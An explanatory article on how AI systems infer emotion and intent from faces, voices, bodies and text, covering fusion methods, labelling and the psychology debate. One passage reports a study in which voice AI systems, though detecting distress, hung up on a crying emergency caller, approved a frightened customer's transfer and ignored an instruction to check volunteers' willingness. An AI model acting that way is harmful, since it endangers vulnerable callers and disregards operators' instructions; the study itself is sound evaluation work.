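# How AI systems infer emotion and intent from human behaviour

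## What does it mean for a machine to read a social cue?

Emotion recognition is the branch of artificial intelligence that estimates what people feel from their faces, voices, movements and words. Related work estimates intent, meaning the goal a person is pursuing or the action they are about to take. Both start from social cues, which are observable behaviours from which a person or a program may infer what someone feels, thinks or intends. Uses include voice agents and assistive robots. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation, deception detection and therapeutic chatbots. A more contentious use is the monitoring of staff at work.

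Suppose a customer phones a shop about a parcel that is a week late. The shop's AI voice agent offers a replacement by Friday, and the customer answers "fine, whatever" in a flat voice. A human clerk would probably think the customer was annoyed and might offer a refund. To do the same, the voice agent has to measure the customer's behaviour, infer a state of mind from it, and act on that inference. Any of these three steps can fail even when the other two succeed.

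### Measuring, inferring and acting

Measurement concerns only what the recording contains, such as a fall in pitch, a late answer or a second word quieter than the first. These are facts about prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing of speech, apart from its words), and anyone with the audio file can check them. Vinciarelli, Pantic and Bourlard (2009), in *Social signal processing*, describe the same division between measurement and interpretation in psychologists' work on faces. A researcher making a "sign judgment" of a furrowed brow records that the eyebrows moved down and together, while one making a "message judgment" records anger. The best-known scheme for sign judgments, the Facial Action Coding System, breaks nearly any expression into numbered, visible muscle movements called action units, nine in the upper face and 18 in the lower. Coders can replay the video to resolve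 a disagreement about an action unit, but not one about whether the person was angry.

"The customer is annoyed" is therefore a different sort of claim from "the pitch fell". The same fall in pitch fits a customer who is resigned, or tired, or content and reading an email, or who always talks like that. The words do not help much either, since "fine" taken literally is positive. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives a sharper example, in which an angry voice says "Well done—now we're both trapped" and a model that relies on the words classifies the speaker as happy. The paper identifies the speech model Whisper as prone to this error.

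Models that interpret speech often rely too heavily on the words. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested three audio models on sentences spoken in seven styles. They named the style correctly 20%, 23% and 54% of the time, against 14% for guessing. One of the weaker two labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughing and whispering, and labelled a weather forecast as neutral in all seven. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found a similar tendency to answer "neutral", even for recordings with no words. These results suggest that many models would label "fine, whatever" as neutral.

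Commercial voice systems can do better at inference and still go wrong at the last step. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on three simulated phone calls in which the speaker's tone of voice contradicted their words. In the first, the system played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and a crying caller insisted that everything was fine. In the second, it played a bank officer, and a frightened customer authorised a transfer of $8,400. In the third, it recruited volunteers for a food drive and got a sarcastic yes. Each system took each call five times. All four hung up on the crying caller and signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time, although the recruiter had been instructed to listen for whether the person's agreement matched their willingness. They approved the frightened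 customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs.

The researchers then replayed the callers' opening lines and asked the systems whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Three of the four systems reliably recognised the emotional delivery. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus answered yes on all 20 plays of each emotional clip and never when the same words were spoken neutrally. A language model given only the transcript never detected distress or fear, so the answers must have come from the voice. These three systems could therefore infer the emotion but did not take it into account in their decisions. An extra instruction not to approve a transfer on words alone if the voice suggested pressure had an effect at the bank, where the systems escalated the frightened request in 15 of 20 runs. With the equivalent instruction for the dispatcher, the systems kept the line open in one of 20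 runs. In the other calls they mentioned the caller's distress more often than before but still hung up.

The percentages are rough because there were only five runs per condition and one script per scenario, and the callers' voices were synthetic. Still, the pattern is too uniform to attribute to chance. The design also shows that the audio alone does not determine the right action. Bartelds and colleagues based their standard for the emergency call on dispatchers' procedures and their standard for the transfer on official guidance to banks. To set a standard for our shop, we would need to know what a needless refund costs and how customers react to a machine that tells them they sound annoyed.

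A machine can respond to a social cue without inferring an emotion from it. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that open when someone grins, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The doors only need to detect the grin and open, regardless of whether the employee is happy. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. Under its *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, software that detects a frown, a smile or a raised voice is not an emotion recognition system unless someone uses the detection to identify or infer an emotion.

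### Explicit and implicit cues

An explicit cue is something a person does to communicate, such as pointing or saying "I'm upset" or "goodbye". Implicit cues, such as a pause, a glance, a change of pitch or a message typed and then deleted, are not meant to communicate. When a customer tells a shop "Fine, whatever" in a flat tone, the words are explicit and the tone is implicit, unless the customer used that tone so that the shop would notice, which makes it explicit too.

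The sociologist Erving Goffman made much the same distinction in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), between the expression a person "gives" and the expression a person "gives off". In the extract reprinted in New Learning Online's *Goffman on the Presentation of Self*, he observes that people check what someone tells them (the first) against the rest of that person's behaviour (the second), which they assume the person controls less. Vinciarelli and colleagues apply this assumption to computing. They class a thumbs-up as a gesture with a fixed, culture-specific meaning, but treat unconscious hair-twisting and pen-fiddling as "honest information" about attitude.

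Once people know that others trust their involuntary behaviour, they have a reason to fake it, and Goffman describes the result as a potentially endless game of concealment and discovery. For example, a caller who learns that a weary sigh brings a refund has a reason to sigh on purpose. Implicit cues therefore become less reliable as speakers learn who is listening and what the cues lead to, so a system that gives them extra weight can make them less informative. Even cues that people give unknowingly can be hard to interpret, since someone may fiddle with a pen from boredom or from stress.

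### Emotion, mood and intent

An emotion, in the usual sense, is a fairly short episode that is about something, here the parcel. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything; the customer may have been low all week. Intent is separate from both. An annoyed customer may intend to accept the replacement, cancel the order or never shop there again, and the voice agent might do better to find out which than to refine its estimate of the annoyance. The EU AI Act puts inferred "emotions or intentions" under one definition but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so if the customer's voice was flat from tiredness, the state behind it was not an emotion under that definition.

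Researchers usually describe emotions in one of two ways. The older way is to sort them into named categories, such as anger or fear. The most common list has six: fear, sadness, happiness, anger, disgust and surprise. Finer lists exist, and Li and colleagues used one with 27 emotions plus "neutral", while noting that no basic set is universally accepted. Categories are convenient because people already use them to talk about emotions, but a classifier can only output emotions on its list. The list of six omits resignation, for example, which is a fair guess at what "fine, whatever" expresses. In 2005, Northeastern Global News reports, emotion recognition software scored the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Those scores add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "none of these".

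The alternative to naming a feeling is to place it on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal (some authors call it activation) runs from calm to excited. Annoyance is unpleasant and somewhat aroused, while resignation is about as unpleasant but calmer. The scales can represent degrees and in-between states that a list of names would force into a single category. However, they don't show what kind of feeling it is or what it is about. Fear and anger can both be very unpleasant and very aroused, so they land on nearly the same spot, though a frightened customer and an angry one need different treatment.

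The two scales also depend on different evidence. Arousal comes across mainly in the sound of speech and valence more in the words, according to *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026). A flat "fine, whatever" is hard to read on both scales, because the voice carries little arousal to detect and "fine" is a literally positive word that can mislead.

### Posed, perceived and felt emotion

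A system learns to recognise emotion from labelled examples. Developers treat each label as the correct answer when they train and score the system. Labels commonly come from three sources, which can give three different labels for the same recording.

A posed label records the emotion someone was told to express. If an actor is told to read a line angrily, the label is "angry" whatever the actor felt. The calls in the test by Bartelds and colleagues had posed labels, because a speech synthesiser produced the crying from a tag in the script. A perceived label records what observers think the person feels, and most training labels are of this kind. A felt label records what the person reports feeling. Felt labels are scarce because only that person can supply them, and he or she may misremember or prefer not to say. For most purposes, though, the system's user wants to know the felt emotion.

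A model trained on one kind of label can fail on another because it learns whatever link exists between the behaviour and the label it was given. If the labels come from observers, a perfect model would reproduce the observers' judgements, including their mistakes. How much that matters depends on how closely observers' ratings match the speakers' own. El-Tawil and colleagues measured this agreement in two collections of recorded speech, using the concordance correlation coefficient, on which 1 means that two sets of ratings match exactly and 0 means that they do not agree at all. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also drops when one set of ratings runs higher or spreads wider than the other.

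The MuSE collection contains unacted monologues whose speakers rated their own state straight afterwards. Speakers and observers agreed modestly on valence (0.30) and not at all on arousal (−0.04). El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on MuSE. On arousal, an audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings but 0.03 against the speakers' own. On valence, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.32 against the speakers' ratings. A developer who tested the audio model only against observers would have found that it predicted their arousal ratings fairly well, but would have missed that it barely predicted the speakers' own.

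The other collection, IEMOCAP, consists of acted conversations. Its speakers and observers agreed far better, at 0.56 on arousal and 0.78 on valence. The researchers suggest that timing explains much of this, because the IEMOCAP actors rated themselves after watching the recordings. By then, they were partly observers themselves. Further training on the actors' self-reports made the audio model worse, cutting its score for felt valence in MuSE from 0.26 to 0.04, while the scores of two text models changed little.

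Encouragingly, the better models' agreement with felt valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the speaker was talking about something of personal significance. This suggests that feelings show more when the subject matters to the speaker. However, the finding needs firmer support, because a language model rated the significance and the researchers checked only a tenth of its scores by hand.

The same problem arises in writing, where there is no voice to interpret. Li and colleagues asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had strangers and language models label the same posts. Agreement with the users' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, depending on the emotion, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On most emotions, the language models matched the users' labels more closely than the strangers did.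 The users reported which emotions they believed their posts expressed, which is close to what they felt but not identical, since someone can write a cheerful post in a bad week.

### From Darwin to multimodal models

The idea that particular emotions have particular outward signs is much older than computing. Vinciarelli and colleagues credit Charles Darwin with first describing the bodily expressions of emotion in animals and humans. In the twentieth century the psychologist Paul Ekman and others argued that the six emotions listed above are basic, and that people everywhere display and recognise them in the face, a claim that psychologists still dispute. The theory appealed to engineers because it gave them a short list of emotions to detect and suggested they could find them in the face.

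Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab gave the engineering field its name with the book *Affective Computing* (1997). Picard's *Affective Computing for HCI* repeats the definition of the field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences" emotion. The field therefore included influencing people's feelings from early on, and one of the Media Lab's aims was to reduce computer users' frustration. In the 2000s a second field, social signal processing, broadened the focus from emotion to behaviour between people, such as turn-taking, politeness, dominance and disagreement. Its researchers never quite agreed on what a social signal is. One definition collected in Vinciarelli's *Introduction* counts signals that are "communicative or informative", which includes both explicit and implicit cues.

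Early systems in both fields relied largely on features that engineers chose by hand, such as average pitch or the distance between the corners of the mouth. *A Comparative Study of Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026) traces the move in video from such features, through neural networks built for a single task, to general-purpose multimodal models, which take in several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. This change blurs the steps that the late parcel example was meant to separate. An engineer using hand-chosen features could look up the pitch reading and judge whether "annoyed" followed from it. A multimodal model can go from the recording to the reply without producing such a reading, which is one reason Bartelds and colleagues had to question their systems separately to find where they failed.

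These models were not built specifically to read social cues, but they read some of them well. *SOCIAL CAPTION* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 943 multiple-choice questions about one-minute videos of people interacting, such as why an audience is laughing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, got 82% right, against about 85% for laypeople. A small model working from the transcript alone still got 65%, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so much of the score came from the words. The researchers gave the models still frames and written dialogue but no sound, because most of the open models could not process audio, so the test leaves out prosody.

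## How do systems read faces, voices and bodies?

Suppose the customer with the late parcel makes a video call this time and smiles while saying "fine, whatever" rather sharply. The shop's system now receives both images and sound. Older systems process each in a fixed series of steps, whereas newer multimodal models merge many of those steps.

### From a face to a label

The system first finds the face. A detector draws a box around it and straightens the image so the eyes are level. Another program then locates landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the mouth and eyes. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit for this kind of analysis, trained on images with 68 or 98 landmarks each. For every landmark, the toolkit computes how probable each position in the image is, then averages the positions, weighted by those probabilities.

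Landmarks show where the mouth is but miss the wrinkles and bulges that a moving muscle makes in the skin. Older toolkits therefore also counted the edges running in each direction in small patches of the image. OpenFace 3.0 replaces this counting with a neural network already trained to recognise faces, and combines the network's output with the landmarks.

The system estimates action units from this description of the face. The customer's smile consists mainly of action unit 12, which pulls up the corners of the lips, and perhaps action unit 6, which raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes. Facial muscles often move together, so OpenFace 3.0 adjusts its estimate for each action unit based on the most similar ones. Some systems also estimate the strength of each action unit, usually on a scale from 0 to 5.

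The last step is to name an emotion. A well-known coding guide lists action units 6 and 12 together as happiness, and 4, 5, 7 and 23 (lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tensed lower eyelids and tightened lips) as anger. Most systems learn the link between face and emotion from examples rather than looking up these combinations. In OpenFace 3.0, the emotion classifier and the action unit detector work side by side from the same description of the face, and the classifier does not use the detector's results. The toolkit could therefore label a frame "happy" without detecting a raised lip corner. A user who saw both results would know that something was wrong, but could not treat the action units as the reason for the label.

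People also move their faces to talk, which makes their expressions harder to read. In *Listen to Your Face*, Meng, Han and Tong (2017) describe how people pronounce the "p" in "parcel". The lips press together (action unit 24) while the jaw drops behind them (26), and then the lips part (25). A dropped jaw is also part of the coding for surprise. A system that judges a single frame from the middle of a word may mistake pronunciation for expression, which is one reason to analyse a sequence of frames.

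### From a voice to numbers

The traditional way to analyse a voice is to cut the recording into frames of a few hundredths of a second and measure the pitch, loudness and spectrum of each. The spectrum is how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. The software then summarises these measurements over the whole clip. *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) does this with eGeMAPS, a standard set of 88 numbers that includes the mean and standard deviation of pitch, loudness and spectral tilt (how steeply the energy falls off towards higher frequencies). A flat delivery would show up as a small standard deviation of pitch.

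Even 88 numbers is small by the field's standards. Researchers designed the set because earlier ones had grown too large, according to Dutta's doctoral thesis, *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026). Summaries of this kind also lose the order of events. The mean and standard deviation of loudness are the same whether "fine" is loud and "whatever" is quiet or the reverse. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* that no one has found a set of measurements that works best everywhere, because voices vary so much with the speaker, the words and the speed of talking.

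In most recent systems, a neural network learns its own measurements from unlabelled speech. Developers hide parts of a recording and train the network to predict them, which it can only do well by learning regularities in how people speak. WavLM, a widely used network of this type, was trained on 94,000 hours of speech, according to *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026). Such a network turns each short stretch of sound into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Unlike pitch or loudness, the individual numbers have no names, and an engineer cannot check them by listening.

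These representations contain a lot of information about emotion. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) left such a network unchanged, trained a simple classifier on top of it, and matched the best published systems that used sound alone. However, Dutta argues that training a network to fill in gaps mostly rewards it for learning what people say, at the expense of how they say it. Peng and colleagues attribute Whisper's reliance on words to its training on speech paired with text.

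One remedy is to train the network more on emotional speech. The model emotion2vec first learns to rebuild hidden parts of emotional speech, then trains further on emotion labels. Dutta instead built a model with two branches, one trained to reproduce acoustic features and the other to capture the meaning of the words.

### Posture, gesture and the body's own signals

To read posture and gesture, software locates joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and follows them from frame to frame. Anger can come with less movement. *Multimodal Emotion Coupling via Speech-to-Facial and Bodily Gestures in Dyadic Interaction* (2025) measured face and hand movement in conversations between two people. When angry speakers talked at the same time as their partner, their faces and hands moved less, and the remaining movement was mostly around the brow and forehead. Speakers labelled neutral also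 moved their faces, since talking itself moves the face.

Skin sensors measure signals that a camera does not normally capture. Electrodes or the light sensor in a watch can record heart rate. Skin conductance, which is how easily a tiny current passes across the skin, rises as the sweat glands become more active. Both indicate arousal better than valence, so they do little to separate delight from fury. Exercise also affects both, and a warm room affects skin conductance. Some laboratories record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2019) cites earlier work in which brain signals and eye movements complemented each other. However, few customers would wear the equipment for a routine enquiry.

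### Training a classifier

Whatever the signal, the system converts each clip into a list of numbers, and a classifier learns from labelled clips to turn that list into an emotion. The classifier starts with arbitrary settings and assigns each emotion a probability. It then receives a penalty, typically the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the labelled emotion. If the label is "angry" and the classifier gave anger 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22; if it gave anger only 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The training program adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over many clips. The developers then test the classifier on new clips, preferably of new people, because it may do well on familiar people only by having learned the quirks of their faces and voices.

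Some emotions are much rarer than others in the training data, and a classifier that never predicted "disgust" might still have a low average penalty. Hu and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for mistakes on rare emotions. They also softened the labels. With eight emotions and 10% softening, for example, a face labelled "happy" would count as 91.25% happy and 1.25% each of the other seven. This discourages the classifier from becoming too certain, which seems sensible when most of the labels are observers' opinions.

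A model's results depend on the choice of clips as well as the formula. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have usually trained and tested each facial analysis model on a single collection of data. A model can do well under those conditions by learning the lighting and camera angles of one laboratory. Wu and colleagues pooled several collections for most of the functions in their own toolkit.

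### Combining the signals

The shop's system now has to draw one conclusion from a smiling face and a sharp voice. The developers can combine these signals early, by joining the numbers from the face and the voice into one list and training a single classifier on it. They can also combine them late, by training a classifier for each signal and then merging the probabilities. *Estimating Presentation Competence using Multimodal Nonverbal Behavioral Cues* (2021) compared the two approaches for rating speakers from their speech, faces and body poses.

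Early combination lets the classifier learn patterns that span both signals, for example that a smile with a sharp voice often means sarcasm. However, the training clips must contain both signals, and the signals may not line up in time. *Spatiotemporal Emotional Synchrony in Dyadic Interactions* (2025) notes that a smile can come before the words it belongs to. Late combination is easier to build and keeps working when the customer turns the camera off, but it never analyses the smile and the voice together.

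A common way to combine the classifiers' outputs late is to multiply their probabilities. Suppose callers are either happy or angry, and both are equally common. The face classifier gives happy 0.6 and angry 0.4, while the voice classifier gives happy 0.2 and angry 0.8. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for happy and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for angry. The system then divides each product by their sum, 0.44, so that the results add up to 1. This gives about 0.27 for happy and 0.73 for angry. The smile lowers the estimate of anger from 0.8 to 0.73, but anger is still more likely than happiness.

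*On the Product Rule for Classification Problems* (Cicconet, 2013) proves that multiplying is correct under two assumptions. One is that the emotions are equally common beforehand (equal priors). When they are not, the system must also divide each product by how common the emotion is. This correction, which follows from the more general formula in *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998), can make a large difference. If only one caller in ten is angry, and both classifiers have taken that into account, the same scores give 0.12 ÷ 0.9 = 0.13 for happy and 0.32 ÷ 0.1 = 3.2 for angry. After rescaling, the probability of anger is 0.96. The face classifier's 0.4 for anger is evidence of anger, even though it is below 0.5, because it is four times the usual rate.

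Cicconet also assumes that the signals are independent once we know the emotion. Among angry callers, for instance, those with angrier faces must be no more likely than the rest to have angrier voices. This is often false. Some people show more emotion than others, so a customer who is too polite to scowl probably won't shout either. Jaw and lip movements also shape the sounds of speech, so closely that Meng and colleagues could detect seven action units from the sound alone. On videos with large head movements or partly hidden faces, their method scored almost twice as high as methods that used the images. Emotion affects these movements too. *MAJIC* (2026), which recognises emotion from the motion of the jaw and face during speech, notes that happy speakers often move their jaws more widely.

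When signals overlap like this, multiplying counts the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, the voice classifier repeats the face classifier, and both give anger a probability of 0.8. Multiplying and rescaling then gives 0.94, although the second score adds no information. Kittler and colleagues concede that independence is unrealistic in many situations, but defend it as a workable approximation. That defence is fair if the system only needs to pick the most likely emotion, but weaker if the shop gives refunds only when the probability of anger passes 0.9.

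The simplest alternative is to average the scores, which in the original example gives happy 0.4 and angry 0.6. With two emotions and two classifiers, averaging and multiplying always choose the same emotion, but with three classifiers they can disagree. Suppose the face and voice classifiers both give anger 0.9, but a coat causes an error in the posture classifier, which gives it 0.01. The average for anger is 0.60, whereas multiplying gives 0.45 and the system picks "happy", because a single score near zero can almost rule out an emotion when scores are multiplied. In experiments by Kittler and colleagues, which included checking people's identities from their faces and voices, averaging beat the other rules because it was less sensitive to errors in individual scores. Developers can also give more weight to the signals they trust, or choose a dominant signal for each emotion, as *Survey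 on RGB, 3D, Thermal, and Multimodal Approaches for Facial Expression Recognition* (2016) describes.

Neural networks have since made it possible to learn a different weighting for each clip. Peng and colleagues built a system that does this for words and tone. It takes the words from Whisper and the tone from a speech-generation model, which needs to preserve prosody to sound natural. The system keeps the stretches with the strongest signal from each source and learns which source to rely on. The researchers tested it on 378 synthetic clips in which the tone contradicts the words, such as a perfunctory "Happy birthday to you, this is a gift for you", and it outperformed the existing systems they compared it with.

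### From a fixed list to free vocabulary

The classifiers described so far choose from a list, but a multimodal model can answer in its own words because it usually has a language model at its core. Encoders turn the images and sound into numbers, and a small adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for text. The model can then process the customer's smile, tone and words together and answer "resigned, irritated", even if no one put "resigned" on a list. In *MER 2026*, Lian, Jia and colleagues (2026) call this a move from "discriminative" emotion recognition to "generative" emotion understanding.

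*MER 2024* (2024) made free-vocabulary emotion recognition a formal competition task, in which entrants had to predict any number of emotions in any category. The reference answers had to be equally free, and *OV-MER* (2024) explains how its researchers produced them. A vision model drafted descriptions of the visual clues in each clip, and people checked them. The audio model the researchers tried had trouble with tone of voice, so they hired annotators to listen for intonation. A language model then merged the clues with the dialogue. The process was so expensive that the competition had only 332 clips with free-vocabulary labels, about three per clip.

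Scoring is also harder, because "furious" should count as correct when the reference answer is "angry". The organisers had a language model sort all the words into groups of synonyms, then compared the groups. Suppose the reference labels are "suspicious", "angry", "dissatisfied" and "questioning", each in its own group, and the system answers "furious", "suspicious" and "sad". Two of its three answers are right, so its precision is 0.67. It has found two of the four reference emotions, so its recall is 0.5. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.57. A system can raise its recall by listing more emotions, although wrong ones lower its precision. The score also depends on which words the language model groups as synonyms.

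*Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of inferring a list of emotions from a clip. It uses the same 332 clips, which come from Chinese television dramas, films and interviews and last 3.9 seconds on average. The most successful method has two stages. First, a video model describes emotional clues in expressions and gestures, while an audio model describes clues in tone, pitch, speed and pauses. A language model then reads these descriptions with the subtitles and infers the emotions. For our customer, the descriptions might mention a brief, tight smile and a clipped second word.

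The researchers also tried a version in which the video and audio models described the clip neutrally instead of looking for emotional clues. This version did worst of the three, mainly because it missed more emotions. Giving the video and subtitles to a single video model came in between; its answers were more often right but left many emotions out. The two-stage method works best when the first stage does some of the interpreting. This makes it harder to separate measurement from inference, because the notes passed to the language model are not neutral evidence for its conclusion.

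The wording of the instructions can make this worse. *MME-Emotion* (2025) includes a sample prompt that asks a model to identify clues in audio, such as crying, laughter, pauses, changes in speech rate and a trembling voice. The prompt also supplies emotion labels and asks which features show that the speaker is feeling those emotions, so the model can look for evidence that fits the labels.

Training a model to name emotions in its own words seems to help it recognise emotions from fixed lists too. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train free-vocabulary recognition, and the model also got better at recognising the basic emotions.

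### Using context

A multimodal model can take account of what has just happened if that information is in the clip or the prompt, whereas a face classifier that receives only a cropped image cannot. Han and colleagues gave seven language models the subtitles alone, then added the programme's title and basic facts about the characters. Precision rose for five of them. Adding the characters' personalities and past experiences then lowered precision for three, perhaps because those descriptions contained emotional words unrelated to the scene. By analogy, knowing that the parcel is a week late might help our shop's system, but a note that the customer is "difficult" could lead it to detect anger in anything they say.

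Context matters most when people have a reason to hide their feelings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes*, discuss a video in which a customer tells a shop employee that he is about to steal some shoes. The employee stays friendly and offers to find another size, but the researchers labelled him surprised and anxious. In scenes like this, current models often mistook displayed behaviour for genuine feeling. When asked to reconstruct a whole episode, they also invented plausible events that were not in the video and based further conclusions on them. The researchers' method first lists what happens in the video, then infers what it means to each person. Each inference must cite the observations or earlier conclusions it rests on, so readers can check it. The method produced fewer invented events.

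Without such a discipline, an explanation in words can be persuasive and wrong. In an example from Dutta, all six listeners judged a recording fearful, but Google's Gemini 3 labelled it happy, explaining that the voice had a bright, "smiling" quality and rose on the word "happened". This is only one recording, but it shows why a description of clues is a weaker safeguard than a pitch reading, because no instrument can measure a "smiling" quality.

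### Watching live

A system on a video call also has to keep up with the conversation. OpenFace 3.0 can analyse a webcam feed in real time without special hardware, partly because it computes its action unit, gaze and emotion estimates from one shared description of the face. The OpenAHBU toolkit, which Wu and colleagues released in November 2026, can also analyse a live camera feed and send its results directly to other software. For most of its functions, it offers at least four models of different sizes, so users can trade some accuracy for speed. When several functions run together, the toolkit uses the results of one to refine another.

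OpenAHBU produces 11 kinds of estimate. Some describe visible features of the face, such as landmarks and action units. Others cover valence and arousal, pain, depression severity and personality. All of them come through the same interface, although they are very different kinds of claim. The pain estimate, for example, predicts how much pain observers would think the person was in, and one of the two personality estimates also predicts observers' impressions.

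Large multimodal models usually skip frames to save time. Han and colleagues sampled their clips at one, two, four and six frames per second, and the three video models whose results they describe did best at two or four. At two frames per second, a customer's smile that lasts a quarter of a second can fall entirely between frames, leaving the model with only the customer's voice and words to interpret.

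## Does outward behaviour reveal what a person feels?

A system can treat the parcel customer's smile as evidence of happiness only if happy people tend to smile and other people tend not to. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far this is true, mostly using evidence from the face. Some, including Paul Ekman, Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, hold that certain emotions have characteristic expressions shared across cultures. Others, of whom Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University is the best known, hold that people construct emotions, and the expressions that go with them, to fit the situation.

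### Two accounts of an angry face

The first account, basic emotion theory, starts from evolution. Widening the eyes in fear may let an animal see more of its surroundings, and wrinkling the nose in disgust may keep out something harmful. Such movements also warn anyone watching, so natural selection could have favoured both making and recognising them. The theory gives each emotion a prototype, a typical pattern of facial movements such as a scowl for anger. Recent versions propose prototypes for more than 20 emotions, including embarrassment, pride and awe.

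The theory allows for angry people who don't scowl and for facial movements that aren't universal. In a reply to Barrett published by the Paul Ekman Group, Ekman and Keltner point out that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. People also follow "display rules", social conventions about which feelings to show. If the customer is angry about the parcel but smiles out of politeness, basic emotion theorists would say that good manners are counteracting the anger's tendency to produce a scowl.

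According to Barrett, the word "anger" covers a varied collection of episodes. An angry person may want to frighten off a rival, keep a job or get a refund, and a scowl helps with only some of these. An angry customer who smiles tightly on a call may therefore not be suppressing anything, because the smile may be what anger looks like in that situation. Observers also need to know the situation to interpret an expression. Barrett describes a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams in a moment of triumph, in which her gaping mouth makes her look terrified.

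Both camps accept that people can be angry without scowling. They disagree about whether a scowl is reliable enough to diagnose anger, and about why an angry person might not scowl. The second disagreement matters to engineers. A better camera might detect traces of a scowl suppressed out of politeness, but if there was never a scowl to suppress, the shop would learn more by checking when the parcel was due.

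### Reliability and specificity

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) argues that an expression must be both reliable and specific to count as a sign of an emotion. Reliability is how often the expression appears when the emotion is present, written P(scowl | angry) for scowling and anger. Specificity is how consistently the expression is absent when the emotion is absent, so it is high when P(scowl | not angry) is low. If a man scowls all day, his scowl is reliable but not specific, so observers can't use it to tell when he is angry.

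The reviewers counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They adapted these bands from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Keltner, so the standard came partly from supporters of basic emotion theory. However, researchers devised the bands for studies in which observers match a photographed face to an emotion word. A defender of the theory could fairly object that the faces people make while feeling an emotion are a harder test.

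An expression must pass two more tests. The pattern has to hold across studies, settings and cultures (generalisability), and the person has to be in the emotional state in question (validity). Validity is the hardest to establish because no instrument detects anger. Barrett and colleagues cite statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments that found no consistent bodily pattern for any emotion category. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. Researchers therefore usually ask people what they feel, or assume that an upsetting film has upset them. If the film didn't upset them, researchers may wrongly treat the absence of a frown as evidence against a link between frowning and being upset.

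### How often the face matches the feeling

The main evidence in the 2019 review is a meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols that combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In studies that instead correlated the strength of the expression with a measure of the emotion, the average correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By the reviewers' standard, this is weak reliability, though still better than chance. An earlier version of the meta-analysis also found better-than-chance results for every emotion it tested except fear.

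The meta-analysis could not give an overall figure for specificity because most of the studies did not report how often an expression appeared without its associated emotion. The reviewers instead relied on examples such as the Duchenne smile (action units 6 and 12), which is often taken as a sign of genuine happiness. People can produce it on purpose when they are not happy. Among judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

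The judo result fits a third tradition, the behavioural ecology view, which treats facial displays as ways of influencing other people. On this view, a smile is evidence of what someone wants from the people present. In *Debate*, Scarantino (2015) questioned the view's leading advocate alongside a constructionist and two basic emotion theorists.

People's expressions agree much more closely when researchers ask them to pose an emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe two such studies, one with students from Canada and Gabon and the other with students from China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. The poses matched the predicted expressions with moderate to strong reliability for anger, fear and surprise, but only weakly for disgust and sadness. One explanation is that people share a stereotype of the angry face but seldom make that face when angry. Another is that deliberate and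 spontaneous expressions are separate systems of communication, and some evidence suggests that different brain circuits control them. In that case, a deliberate scowl could be a good explicit cue to anger even if a spontaneous scowl is a poor implicit one.

The evidence that facial expressions of emotion are universal has a large gap. As of 2019, the reviewers could not find any study that measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Researchers had mostly shown people in these societies photographs of faces and asked what the expressions meant.

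Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements carry information, but not reliably or specifically enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state from them. Basic emotion theorists attribute the shortfall to display rules, deliberate control and cultural "dialects" of expression. These could reasonably explain why an angry but polite customer doesn't scowl. But the explanation supports the theory only if it predicts when the scowl will disappear, because otherwise it could excuse any result. Barrett's account must also make predictions, since almost any face can be said to fit its situation after the fact. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that experiments rarely test specific predictions about context and usually just compare the standard expressions with chance.

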